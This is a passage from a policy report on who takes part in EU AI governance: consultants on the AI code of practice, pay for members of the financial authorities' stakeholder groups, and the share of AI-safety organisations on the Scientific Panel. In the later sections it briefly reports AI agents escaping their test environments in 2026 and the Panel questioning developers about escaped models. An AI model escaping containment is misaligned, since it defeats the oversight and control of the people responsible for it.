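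In June 2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants the AI Office had hired, not about access to the chairs. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners accused two of the three contractors, Wavestone and Intellera, of having a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone, for example, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

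The campaigners' sources said the contractors' work included reviewing or summarising the written comments. If so, a biased summary would have most harmed organisations that had no other way to reach the chairs. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such business ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. No outcome of the complaint seems to be public.

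The Ombudsman closed a separate inquiry connected with the code in October 2026, but that inquiry concerned data on AI models' energy use (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)).

### The power to refuse

Providers also had influence outside the meetings, because the code would achieve little if they refused to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission had to concede enough to get providers to sign, or the work would be wasted.

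The threat had limits because the AI Act is binding. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to prove that it complies, which may be more work. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could also give the code general validity without the companies' agreement. By March 2026, 24 providers had signed, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta still refused.

NGOs had no equivalent threat to make. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, withdrew from the process in protest. Others considered leaving but feared that the code would become weaker without them. But one representative said that if they stayed, their presence would help the Commission present the result as legitimate.

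## Does paying members change who takes part?

The EU's financial authorities have paid some of their outside advisers for more than a decade, and two of the authorities now pay more than twice as much per meeting as in early 2020. There is no clear sign that more people have applied as a result. But this is weak evidence about the effect of pay, because the 2019 reform that strengthened the advisers' right to be paid also gave the financial industry more seats.

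### What the law promised and what the authorities pay

The three authorities are EBA for banking, ESMA for securities markets and EIOPA for insurance and pensions. Four councils, officially called stakeholder groups, advise them. Redert and Bursens studied all of these except ESMA's.

Before the reform, the 2010 laws that created the authorities already required "adequate compensation" for members who represented non-profit organisations, though not for industry representatives. Since January 2020, when the reform took effect, the amended *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010) has required EBA to consider members' preparatory and follow-up work when setting compensation, and to pay at least the "reimbursement rates" of EU officials.

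Better Finance and four other consumer and family organisations pointed out in their letter *Reform of the European Supervisory Authorities and financial consumer protection* (2020) that the cited part of the officials' staff rules has only one article, which covers officials' expenses, not their salaries. The legal minimum therefore guarantees payment for members' work but leaves the amount largely to the authorities.

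ESMA's current rates took effect in November 2025, under its *On the reimbursement of travel expenses and allowances for external persons* (2025). EBA adopted the same rates in April 2026, in its *Decision on reimbursements and allowances for external persons* (2026).

| What the member does | Rate in early 2020 | Rate now at ESMA and EBA |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares for a meeting | €150 | €220 |
| Attends for a full day | €150 | €220 |
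| Does follow-up work | No separate payment | €220 |
| Total for a one-day meeting | €300 | €660 |

ESMA and EBA also revised their rules in mid-2020, so the increase may have come in more than one step.

ESMA's group usually meets five times a year. An eligible member now receives €3,300 for five one-day meetings, enough to cover just over eight days of a policy specialist's time at the €400 a day used earlier. Members can receive less for online meetings, because the authorities halve the attendance payment if a meeting lasts four hours or less. A member can receive no more than €10,000 a year, including travel and hotels. A member who attends five one-day meetings would exceed that limit only if trips cost more than about €1,340 each.

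The authorities pay independent academics and members who represent consumers, other users of financial services, employees and small firms. These members hold 17 of the 30 seats at EBA and ESMA. ESMA requires small-firm representatives to explain in a letter why they can't cover the cost themselves.

The fee seems to go to the member personally, since members serve as individuals and the authorities ask for a private person's bank details on their forms. If a consumer group's employee prepares for meetings during office hours, the group still pays the employee's salary, so the seat costs it as much as before unless the employee passes on the fee.

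### Why user groups called the pay inadequate

The €150 rate had not changed since at least 2014. In their 2020 letter, the five organisations calculated that it came to €18.75 an hour before tax, compared with a basic salary of more than €27 an hour for the most junior graduate officials in the EU institutions. Those officials could start with a three-year degree and no experience, while members of the stakeholder groups needed at least four years of relevant experience and usually had much more. The UK's financial regulator paid ordinary members of its consumer panel £400 a day.

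The new rate of €220 works out to €27.50 an hour over an eight-hour day, almost exactly the letter's figure for a junior official. By that comparison, the authorities have met the complaint about the hourly rate, but only at a junior level. They pay much more for other outside work. Members of the joint board that hears appeals against the authorities' decisions receive €100 an hour. Deciding a legal case carries more responsibility than giving advice, so some difference is reasonable.

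In June 2024, before the latest increase, *SMSG* (2024), the end-of-term report of ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, recommended raising advisers' pay to the levels EU bodies offered when they hired experts. The demand came from more than consumer groups, since 13 of the group's 30 members represented the financial industry and could not receive the money.

The letter's other complaint was about work between meetings, which the new rates only partly address. ESMA and EBA pay nothing for sub-group meetings, where members usually draft the advice. The €220 for follow-up is the same whether a member writes a long opinion or just reads the minutes.

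EBA's Banking Stakeholder Group met 15 times between 2020 and 2024, plus seven times with EBA's board (EBA Banking Stakeholder Group, 2024). Between those meetings, the leaders of its working groups held another 40 coordination meetings, and the working groups held calls to discuss their drafts. Redert and Bursens found that business members had their greatest advantage in working groups, so the authorities have left unpaid the part of the job where pay might have made the most difference.

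### Who drafted the advice at ESMA

ESMA's group lists the rapporteurs for each paper it produced between July 2020 and June 2024. There were 43, excluding the end-of-term report. The breakdown by the interest each rapporteur represented is surprising.

| Who the rapporteur represented | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, users or employees | 17 | 40% |
| Academics | 14 | 33% |
| Financial firms | 10 | 23% |
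| Financial firms and users jointly | 2 | 5% |

Members who qualified for pay led the drafting of 31 of the 43 papers on their own. Financial firms had 43% of the seats but led fewer than a quarter of the papers. This is unexpected given the interviews with members of the other three groups.

But two people did most of the user side's work. Christian Stiefmueller, who represented consumers, was rapporteur for nine papers, mostly on rules for the computer systems of banks and other financial firms. Chris Vervliet, the only employees' representative, was rapporteur for six. The other 11 members on that side led two papers between them and shared two more with industry members.

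Pay probably doesn't explain this pattern. Every eligible member could claim the same allowances, and rapporteurs got nothing extra. Expertise and spare time are more likely explanations. Some of the nine papers were also joint opinions with the other authorities' groups, and these came in batches. Rapporteurs don't necessarily write most of the text either, because other members of a working group can supply or rewrite paragraphs.

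Stiefmueller also sat on EBA's group, where he helped to coordinate the working groups on bank capital and on failing banks. Financial institutions had seven of the ten members in the first and five of the seven in the second, and he was the only consumer representative in either. In the working group on consumer protection, consumers had six of the 12 members. So user representatives put most of their effort into the subjects closest to their own work, and one unusually active person covered the technical ones. If he had left, consumers would have lost their only representative on bank capital, even though the group would have lost only one of its 30 members.

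### Did more people apply?

EIOPA has published the total number of applications for its insurance and pensions groups. The earliest figure comes from *EIOPA appoints new members of stakeholders groups* (2016), a notice by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. The later ones come from EIOPA (2018), EIOPA (2020) and EIOPA (2024).

| Year | Applications | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 176 | 23 |
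| 2018 | 215 | 25 |
| 2020, first call after the reform | 158 | 26 |
| 2024 | 179 | 28 |

Applications fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2020, although the reform had just strengthened the right to compensation. By 2024 they were back to roughly their 2016 level. These totals provide no evidence that better pay brought in more people.

The totals can't rule it out either, because they don't separate industry from non-profits. If non-profits had sent 60 of the 215 applications in 2018 and 75 of the 158 in 2020, their applications would have risen by a quarter while the total fell by about a quarter. The reform also extended terms from two and a half years to four, which may have put off people who could not commit for so long. The pandemic may also have reduced applications in 2020.

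Applicants also knew little about the pay. In its February 2020 *Call for expression of interest*, the European securities authority, ESMA, told applicants that compensation "can be provided" to academics and members from non-profits, but it gave no amount. Applications closed on 29 March, and ESMA did not adopt its new payment rules until 27 May, so a consumer group had to guess the amount when deciding whether it could afford the seat. ESMA also warned in the call that members would have to do "significant work" to prepare the group's advice.

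Better Finance (2024) reported 171 eligible applicants for ESMA's 30 seats in 2024, almost six for each. An authority with that many applicants might see no reason to pay, even though the total includes industry applicants whose employers cover their time and so doesn't show how many consumer specialists stayed away.

The next full calls, due when the present terms end in 2028, should offer a better test because applicants will be able to look up the €220 rates before they apply. If the authorities published applications by type of organisation for both 2024 and 2028, anyone could see whether the share from non-profits had risen.

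### The reform also moved seats to industry

The old law reserved ten of ESMA's 30 seats for the financial industry and at least five for academics. The reform gave industry 13 seats and academics exactly four, at both ESMA and EBA. Consumers, users, employees and small firms share the remaining 13.

Better Finance's *EU Citizens as Users sidelined in favour of Financial Industry* (2020) compares the groups' membership before and after the change.

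| Group | Consumers and users, 2018 | Consumers and users, 2020 | Industry, 2018 | Industry, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 12 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Banking | 9 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Insurance | 10 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Pensions | 8 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Total of 120 seats | 39 (33%) | 33 (28%) | 47 (39%) | 57 (48%) |

Consumers and users lost six seats, and industry gained ten. Better Finance, which did the count, is an interested party and had to make judgements, such as counting professional associations as industry. But ESMA's own membership list for the securities group also shows ten consumer and user seats.

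Paying members can't make a group more balanced once a law fixes the number of seats for each side. If 100 more consumer groups had applied to ESMA in 2020, industry would still have received 13 seats. More applicants might have given the authority a better choice of people for the other seats, but a count of members wouldn't show that.

The quota helped the user side in one way, by guaranteeing 13 seats to a broad category whose representation otherwise depends on officials' judgement. ESMA's advisers objected to the quota partly because it left the authority no room to adjust the mix of members and because academics had often helped the two sides to agree.

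Four years after the reform, the banking group still reported that industry and user representatives were unequal in numbers and resources, which made it hard to agree on joint papers. In July 2024, Better Finance (2024) said that it and its members held 12 seats across the four groups, but that end-users still had far fewer seats than the industry.

### A group whose members received €10,000 a year

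The Commission paid much more to members of the Financial Services User Group, which it set up to counter the industry's lobbying. In 2014 each of the 20 members received an annual fee of €10,000, plus travel money and meeting allowances, according to the group's own *FSUG response to the European Ombudsman’s public consultation* (2014). Better Finance said members of the financial authorities' groups could earn at most €1,650 a year, about a sixth of that fee, for work it considered more technical.

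At €400 a day, €10,000 would pay for 25 days, more than the hypothetical 20-day seat requires. The whole group cost €200,000 a year in fees. The Commission reserved the group for people who represented users or had expertise from users' point of view, so it would have had no industry majority whatever the fee. The Commission can therefore pay a realistic fee when it wants to hear from people without corporate employers, but this case doesn't show that the fee attracted more or better applicants.

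A new group on the same model would presumably need an exception to the Commission's 2016 rules, because its members would represent a shared interest.

The members said that inadequate compensation was an important reason why civil-society organisations didn't apply for expert groups, and that pay was a key remedy but not enough on its own. Many consumer organisations had so few specialists that lending one to an expert group would harm their main work, even if the Commission covered the cost. In some southern and newer EU countries, consumer groups could not afford to employ a financial specialist at all.

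A fee can compensate an organisation that already employs someone who understands AI, but an organisation without such a person would need several years of steady funding to hire and train one. The user group also suggested cheaper help, including summaries of key documents and briefings for consumer representatives. It proposed funding national user groups through a levy on companies that sell financial products to the public.

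### Evidence from legislatures and public hearings

In a 2016 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Nicholas Carnes and Eric Hansen compared American state legislatures, where salaries range from $100 a year in New Hampshire to more than $100,000 in California. They found that working-class representation was the same or worse in the states that paid more. Higher salaries seemed to make the job more attractive to professionals who already earned a lot.

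The evidence from state legislatures is stronger than the EIOPA totals, because salaries vary so much between states and the researchers knew who held the seats. It doesn't apply directly to advisory bodies, though, because a legislator's salary can replace another job and €3,300 a year can't. Candidates also need money and contacts to win an election, and the salary starts only after they win.

The finding suggests that a fee open to everybody could make seats more competitive without helping the people it was meant for. The financial authorities avoid most of this problem by excluding industry representatives from the fee, but this depends on classifying members correctly. In 2014 the Financial Services User Group complained that auditing firms, professional associations and rating agencies had taken seats meant for "users of financial services", so a fee for users would have gone to them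 instead.

Some regulators pay for the work of taking part rather than for membership. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity and gas rates, can order a utility to pay the costs of a group that represents customers in its hearings, including lawyers and expert witnesses. The group has to show that taking part would otherwise cause it significant financial hardship, and that it made a substantial contribution to the decision. Because payment comes afterwards, a group without savings may be unable to take part. Until 1996, Ontario had a scheme that awarded money in advance, paid by the company whose project was under review.

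Such schemes would suit advisory bodies whose members can't afford their own research, which was true of some members of the financial councils. But individual contributions would be harder to judge than at a hearing, where officials can assess whether a group's evidence affected the decision. An advisory body works on many subjects at once, and its members share the credit for a joint report. It would be simpler to give each non-profit member a small research budget and publish how they spent it.

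### The case against paying

The American findings support one objection, that pay may attract the wrong applicants, who might seek a seat for the income or make a career of sitting on several bodies. At €3,300 a year this is unlikely, and the authorities still choose among the applicants. The risk would grow with the fee, especially among freelance consultants, who could also use the seat to find clients.

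Another objection is that payment may weaken people's sense of public duty. A professor who volunteers might start to ask whether €27.50 an hour is worth it. An employee of a consumer organisation has less voluntary motivation to lose, because the seat is already part of a paid job. ESMA and EBA let members decline the allowance, and they could publish how many do, which would give a rough idea of how much the money matters.

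Cost is a weak objection to paying members at present rates. If all 17 eligible members of EBA's or ESMA's group attended five one-day meetings a year, their allowances would total €56,100, less than one specialist's salary at the rate of €88,000 a year used for standards work. If each member also claimed ten days for drafting at €220 a day, the total would rise to €93,500.

The most serious objection to paying members is that they may become dependent on the officials they advise. An authority that chooses the members, sets the fee and decides on reappointment could favour people who cause little trouble. Members who need the money would have the most reason to avoid displeasing the authority.

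There is some evidence that paid members still criticise. The Financial Services User Group told the Ombudsman that the Commission's pensions forum had one user representative among 45 members, and that the authorities were breaking the law on compensation. ESMA's group complained in public about short deadlines and low pay. This evidence is limited, because these are fairly safe subjects and members who kept quiet left no record. Fixed, published rates help protect critics, because an official can't cut one awkward member's fee. Industry members also depend on whoever pays them, and their employers pay them much larger sums.

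An authority could reduce the dependence further by having a separate body handle the payments, or by giving members a single long term. Neither would stop officials from leaving critics out when they choose members, but officials can do that whether or not the seat is paid.

### The dispute over EU grants to NGOs

The same worry about dependence led to a political dispute over EU operating grants, which many NGOs in Brussels receive for staff and running costs, not for a particular seat. In early 2025 members of the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of using grants from its LIFE environment programme to pay green groups to lobby for its own policies. In April the Commission acknowledged that some of the funded work programmes had included undue lobbying. The same month, the EU's Court of Auditors reported that information about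 EU money for NGOs was too fragmented. Parliament later set up a working group to scrutinise the grants.

The critics have a point that the public should be able to see who pays an organisation that claims to speak for it. Their argument is weaker as a case against funding advisers. A grant agreement that specifies which politicians to lobby is very different from a flat fee that members earn for reading papers and attending a meeting, whatever they advise.

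For advisory bodies, the grants probably matter more than the fees. A consumer or environmental group needs a specialist on staff to make use of a seat. If it lost an operating grant that paid for that specialist, €3,300 a year in meeting allowances would replace less than 4% of the €88,000 cost.

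## Are organisations focused on AI safety crowded out?

The cost of an unpaid seat probably doesn't keep out safety-focused organisations, the non-profits and research groups mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Donors pay their specialists' salaries, and the organisations' staff hold at least 11 of the 60 places on the Commission's Scientific Panel. These organisations are much scarcer on bodies with a broad membership, where business heavily outnumbers them. But the field is small, and some governments have lost interest in it for reasons that paying members would not change.

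### How they differ from rights, consumer and labour groups

Digital-rights groups, consumer associations and trade unions usually start from the people an AI system affects, such as a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool, so they care most about the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Safety-focused organisations are more likely to ask whether a powerful model could help someone build a weapon, or act in ways its developer can't control, so they care most about the Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models.

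The aims of safety organisations and rights groups overlap on enforcement, since both want the authorities to check companies' claims about themselves. In November 2026 three safety-focused organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, as Uuk reported. The rights groups that complained in April about the delay to the Advisory Forum also wanted outside scrutiny of how officials applied the Act.

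Some subjects concern both kinds of group. Manipulation by chatbots, for example, can harm an individual consumer and could also be dangerous on a large scale. But a person who works on both kinds of harm has to divide their time between them, and the two kinds of group often compete for the same few non-commercial seats.

### Who pays for the work

The best-known donor to AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the funder spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, covering technical research, training and policy worldwide. That is less than a third of the €151 million a year that the technology industry was spending on lobbying the EU alone by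 2025.

A single gift can also transform an organisation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. The institute campaigns on severe AI risks and publishes a newsletter on the AI Act. It also does policy work, makes grants to others and covers subjects other than AI.

Rights-based work draws on a wider range of smaller sources. The European AI & Society Fund, which started in 2020, pools money from several foundations for groups that work on AI and people's rights in Europe. It operates on a much smaller scale than Coefficient Giving. Trade unions have members' subscriptions. Consumer groups and unions can get EU grants, such as the €366,000 a year that the European trade union confederation receives for all its standards work. Some groups also ask the public for money.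 Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* invites readers to become supporters for as little as €1 a month.

These sums don't show which side has more money for advisory work in Brussels. A safety donor's total may be mostly grants to laboratories that will never apply for a seat, and a union's budget mostly pays for work unrelated to AI. For an unpaid seat, it matters more whether an organisation already employs someone whose job includes such work.

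On that measure, safety-focused organisations seem better placed. Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*, a profile of the Scientific Panel's vice-chair, lists his job as executive director of The Future Society alongside roles in three OECD working groups on AI, a panel of forecasters and a project on AI risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Until 2024 he also represented Belgium on JTC 21, the European committee that drafts AI standards, and on its international counterpart. If his five current outside roles and the vice-chair's post each took ten days a year, they would take up 60 days, more than a quarter of a working year. An organisation can release its director for that long only if its funders regard the work as part of what they are paying for.

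Ana Rozanova's position on the Forum is probably more typical of a small rights group. She represents a network of Roma organisations, the only Roma civil-society group with a seat. According to ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026), she is both its communications and campaigns manager and its contact person for AI. If a campaign takes up her week, the network may have nobody to send, and Roma communities would then have no one there to speak for them.

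### Counting safety specialists on the Scientific Panel

The Commission's web list of the Panel gives each member's nationality but not their employer. This count includes members best known for working at a non-profit or research group that focuses mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It leaves out university staff, even those who study the same risks, because universities pay them whether or not safety donors exist. Someone may have changed jobs, so the total could be wrong by one or two.

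| Organisation | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, Charlotte Stix |
| METR | Michael Chen, Hjalmar Wijk |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Mantas Mazeika |
| The Future Society | Nicolas Moës |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave |
| Alignment Research Center | Jacob Hilton |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Markus Anderljung |
| LawZero | Yoshua Bengio |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Miles Brundage |

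That makes 11 of the 60, or 18%. Bengio is also a university professor, but he founded LawZero to work on safer AI.

A looser definition raises the total. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career on extreme risks from technology, but he works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI more broadly. According to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo also belong to the centre, and Stix and another Panel member used to. Adding the three Panel members now at the centre brings the total to 14, or 23%. Some of the ten Panel members affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, also work on safety, including Maksym Andriushchenko at the ELLIS institute in Tübingen (ELLIS, 2026).

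Even 18% is a large share for such a small field. Academic AI research employs far more people than these nonprofits do, so a Panel that drew on both in proportion to their size would have only a few members from the organisations in the table. The Panel was also hard to get onto. Michely (2026), in *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office*, reported more than 1,000 applicants, so the Commission accepted fewer than 6%, compared with about a quarter for the Forum.

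Officials had good reason to want these people. Seven months before the list came out, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a conservative member of the European Parliament, argued that the Panel needed people who had tested general-purpose models while working outside the leading companies. Zenner (2025) added in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that earlier expert groups had relied on AI generalists, with mixed results. This is the trade in information that Bouwen described. Few others outside the companies have tested models as much as METR and Apollo Research.

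The nationality rule probably kept the share down. People in the table got six of the 49 places (12%) that the Commission gave to people from the EU, Norway and Iceland, and five of the 11 places (45%) for everyone else. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because most of these organisations are in the United States or Britain. The Future of Life Institute had argued in its comments on the draft rules that expertise on AI risks was scarce worldwide and that the Panel should reflect the international field while Europeans kept a majority. The final rules reserved four-fifths of the places for Europeans.

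The rule could also be avoided, because it applies to a person's nationality and not their employer's. Mazeika fills a Lithuanian place although his employer is American, and Wijk fills a Swedish one.

### The Forum is a different matter

The rights groups are strongest on the Advisory Forum, whose non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, comes from one of them. ECNL counted 36 people from registered non-profits among the Forum's 174 members, but did not separate safety groups from rights groups.

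The count of 36 non-profits still gives a rough ceiling on how many Forum seats safety-focused organisations hold. They would need 32 seats to match their 18% share of the Panel. ECNL, the Roma network, Lázaro Cabrera's organisation and the digital policy group Open Future are all on the Forum, and none is mainly about severe risks. If those four are among the 36, safety-focused organisations would need every other non-profit seat to reach 18%. They almost certainly don't hold them all, because the non-profits also include trade associations and other rights groups. A safety group could have registered in some other form, but there can't be many that did.

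A smaller share does not show that anyone kept them out. The Forum advises on the whole Act, including AI in schools, workplaces and policing, and most safety-focused organisations have little to say about those. An organisation with one suitable person might also have preferred the Panel, which was open to applications at the same time.

The Panel is also closer to the decisions that these organisations care about. According to the European Commission, the Panel met on 23 November 2026 and discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Most of these topics would fit a safety group's research plan. Manipulation also concerns rights groups, but none of the 60 members seems to be best known for working at a digital-rights group, consumer association or union.

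### Who wrote the safety chapter of the code?

The code of practice for general-purpose models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the few developers of the most advanced models need the safety and security chapter. Nine of the 13 independent experts who led the drafting worked on that chapter, in three working groups.

| Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
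| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical ways to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| How companies manage risk | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Counted the same way as the Panel's members, two of the nine came from safety-focused organisations, Anderljung from GovAI and Privitera from the KIRA Center in Berlin. Bengio is not counted because he launched LawZero only in June 2025, a month before the code came out. Most of the others were at universities. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes all the leaders as academics and researchers, and reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

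It is unclear whether the Commission paid them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls them independent experts and does not mention a fee, which is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Zenner credited much of the code's success to the vice-chairs, who he said "put in countless hours". One day a week from October 2024 to July 2025 would come to about 40 days, or €16,000 at the €400 daily rate used earlier, and the true figure may be several times higher.

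If there was no fee, universities and donors covered most of that cost. GovAI has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so an American foundation may in effect have funded part of the work on an EU code. To avoid this, the Commission would have had to pay at least €16,000 more per person, which is little for a text that governs some of the world's richest companies.

Three of the nine (Samwald, Bengio and Anderljung) now sit on the Scientific Panel, as does Céline Castets-Renard, who worked on the chapters about transparency and copyright. They know the code very well, which is useful when the AI Office wants advice on it, but some of the people advising on how well the code works also helped to write it.

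At least one company seems to have found the safety chapter more acceptable than the rest of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. After Google and Microsoft asked them to, the chairs had also made it optional for developers to address the risk of discrimination, but developers still had to address loss of human oversight. Rights groups had more reason to be disappointed with the outcome than safety groups did.

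### The complaint about donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the rules Open Philanthropy's network favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

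The funder had ties to those companies. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

A fellow in a senator's office works as one of the senator's staff, often out of public view, while the Commission publishes the names and declarations of interest of Scientific Panel members. In both cases, though, a donor pays for time that the government gets for free. Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as a subsidy fits both well, because the donor only has to fund the participation of people who already share its concerns.

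Businesses do the same thing and attract much less comment. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for another set of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Somebody else pays for the time of every member of an unpaid body, so it would be odd to object to the foundation's money and accept the companies'. The better objection is that if donors who worry about severe risks pay for 20 specialists and donors who worry about discrimination pay for two, officials will hear about severe risks ten times as often, regardless of which subject matters more.

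The Panel may be an example of this. Its remit explains much of its membership, but someone chose that remit, and a body set up to look for systemic risks in general-purpose models was bound to need the people safety donors had spent years training.

### The complaint about industry

Safety-focused organisations could reply that they are still tiny compared with the companies they want to regulate. They account for nine of the 190 entries (5%) on the American AI Consortium's list, against 58% for business. Canada's task force had one member from a safety non-profit. The US president's science council had none among its first 13 members.

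They also depend on the political mood. The American government removed the word "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". In the EU, the Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and by October the Commission was being criticised for enforcing the Act slowly and with too few staff.

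But the Omnibus hurt rights groups and unions more than safety groups, because it mostly affected those that care about high-risk systems. The rules for the most advanced models stayed in force, and AI agents escaping their test environments in the summer of 2026 made officials more interested in them. According to the same newsletter, the EU has backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If governments set it up, they will want the people in the table above.

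Politics also explains the American cases better than cost does. A safety group that could easily spare the time got no place on the president's council because the president chose other people. The consortium now takes qualified members in the order they apply, and its nine entries may represent a large share of the American safety organisations with something technical to offer. Neither case fits the definition of crowding out, in which a group is weaker than its numbers and interest would predict because it can't meet the costs.

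### What a few donors can do to independence

A non-profit with ten staff that gets 70% of its money from one donor would lose seven jobs if that donor left. With ten equal donors, it would lose one job if one of them left. Several safety-focused organisations have relied on a single donor for close to 70% of their money, because so few foundations fund this work. Their directors have reason to choose projects the donor would like, even without being told to.

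The donors probably have the most influence before anyone applies for a seat, because they decide which organisations exist and which subjects have a full-time specialist. Panel members sign a declaration of commitment, sit in a personal capacity and can't easily be told what to write. But employers don't always treat the seat as purely personal. *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (CAIS, 2026) describes CAIS's mission as turning safety research into governance, and adds that the Panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective".

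The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover ties to AI providers. Members must declare recent research support, which might include a grant from Coefficient Giving. That declaration wouldn't necessarily show that a donor owns shares in a provider, as Moskovitz did after investing in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and another large donor to safety work, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

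There is no sign that this has made the Panel lenient with Anthropic, one of the two companies its members helped the AI Office question about escaped models. But one set of questions is weak evidence, and a donor with shares might want stricter rules anyway, if they believed the risks were real or expected smaller competitors to struggle with the rules. The Commission could ask members to name their employers' largest donors, which would take a few minutes and let outsiders judge for themselves. Rights groups on the Forum would have to accept the same rule, since some of them also rely on a few foundations.

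More donors would help, but they are hard to find. If companies paid, the evaluators would depend on the firms they test. Governments could pay through grants, but the dispute over EU money for environmental groups suggests that opponents would soon object. Zenner proposed accepting some ties with industry, such as research grants and contracts to test models, as long as enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial. The same approach would work for donors. One foundation is unlikely to decide the advice of a Panel with 11 members from donor-funded organisations and 49 others, particularly as a formal warning about a model needs a majority.

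The counts don't include how many people applied from each kind of organisation, so they can't establish that officials preferred safety specialists or that rights groups stayed away because of the cost. A breakdown of the 1,000 or more applications to the Panel would show whether officials preferred safety specialists. Finding out whether cost deterred rights groups would require evidence from organisations that never applied.
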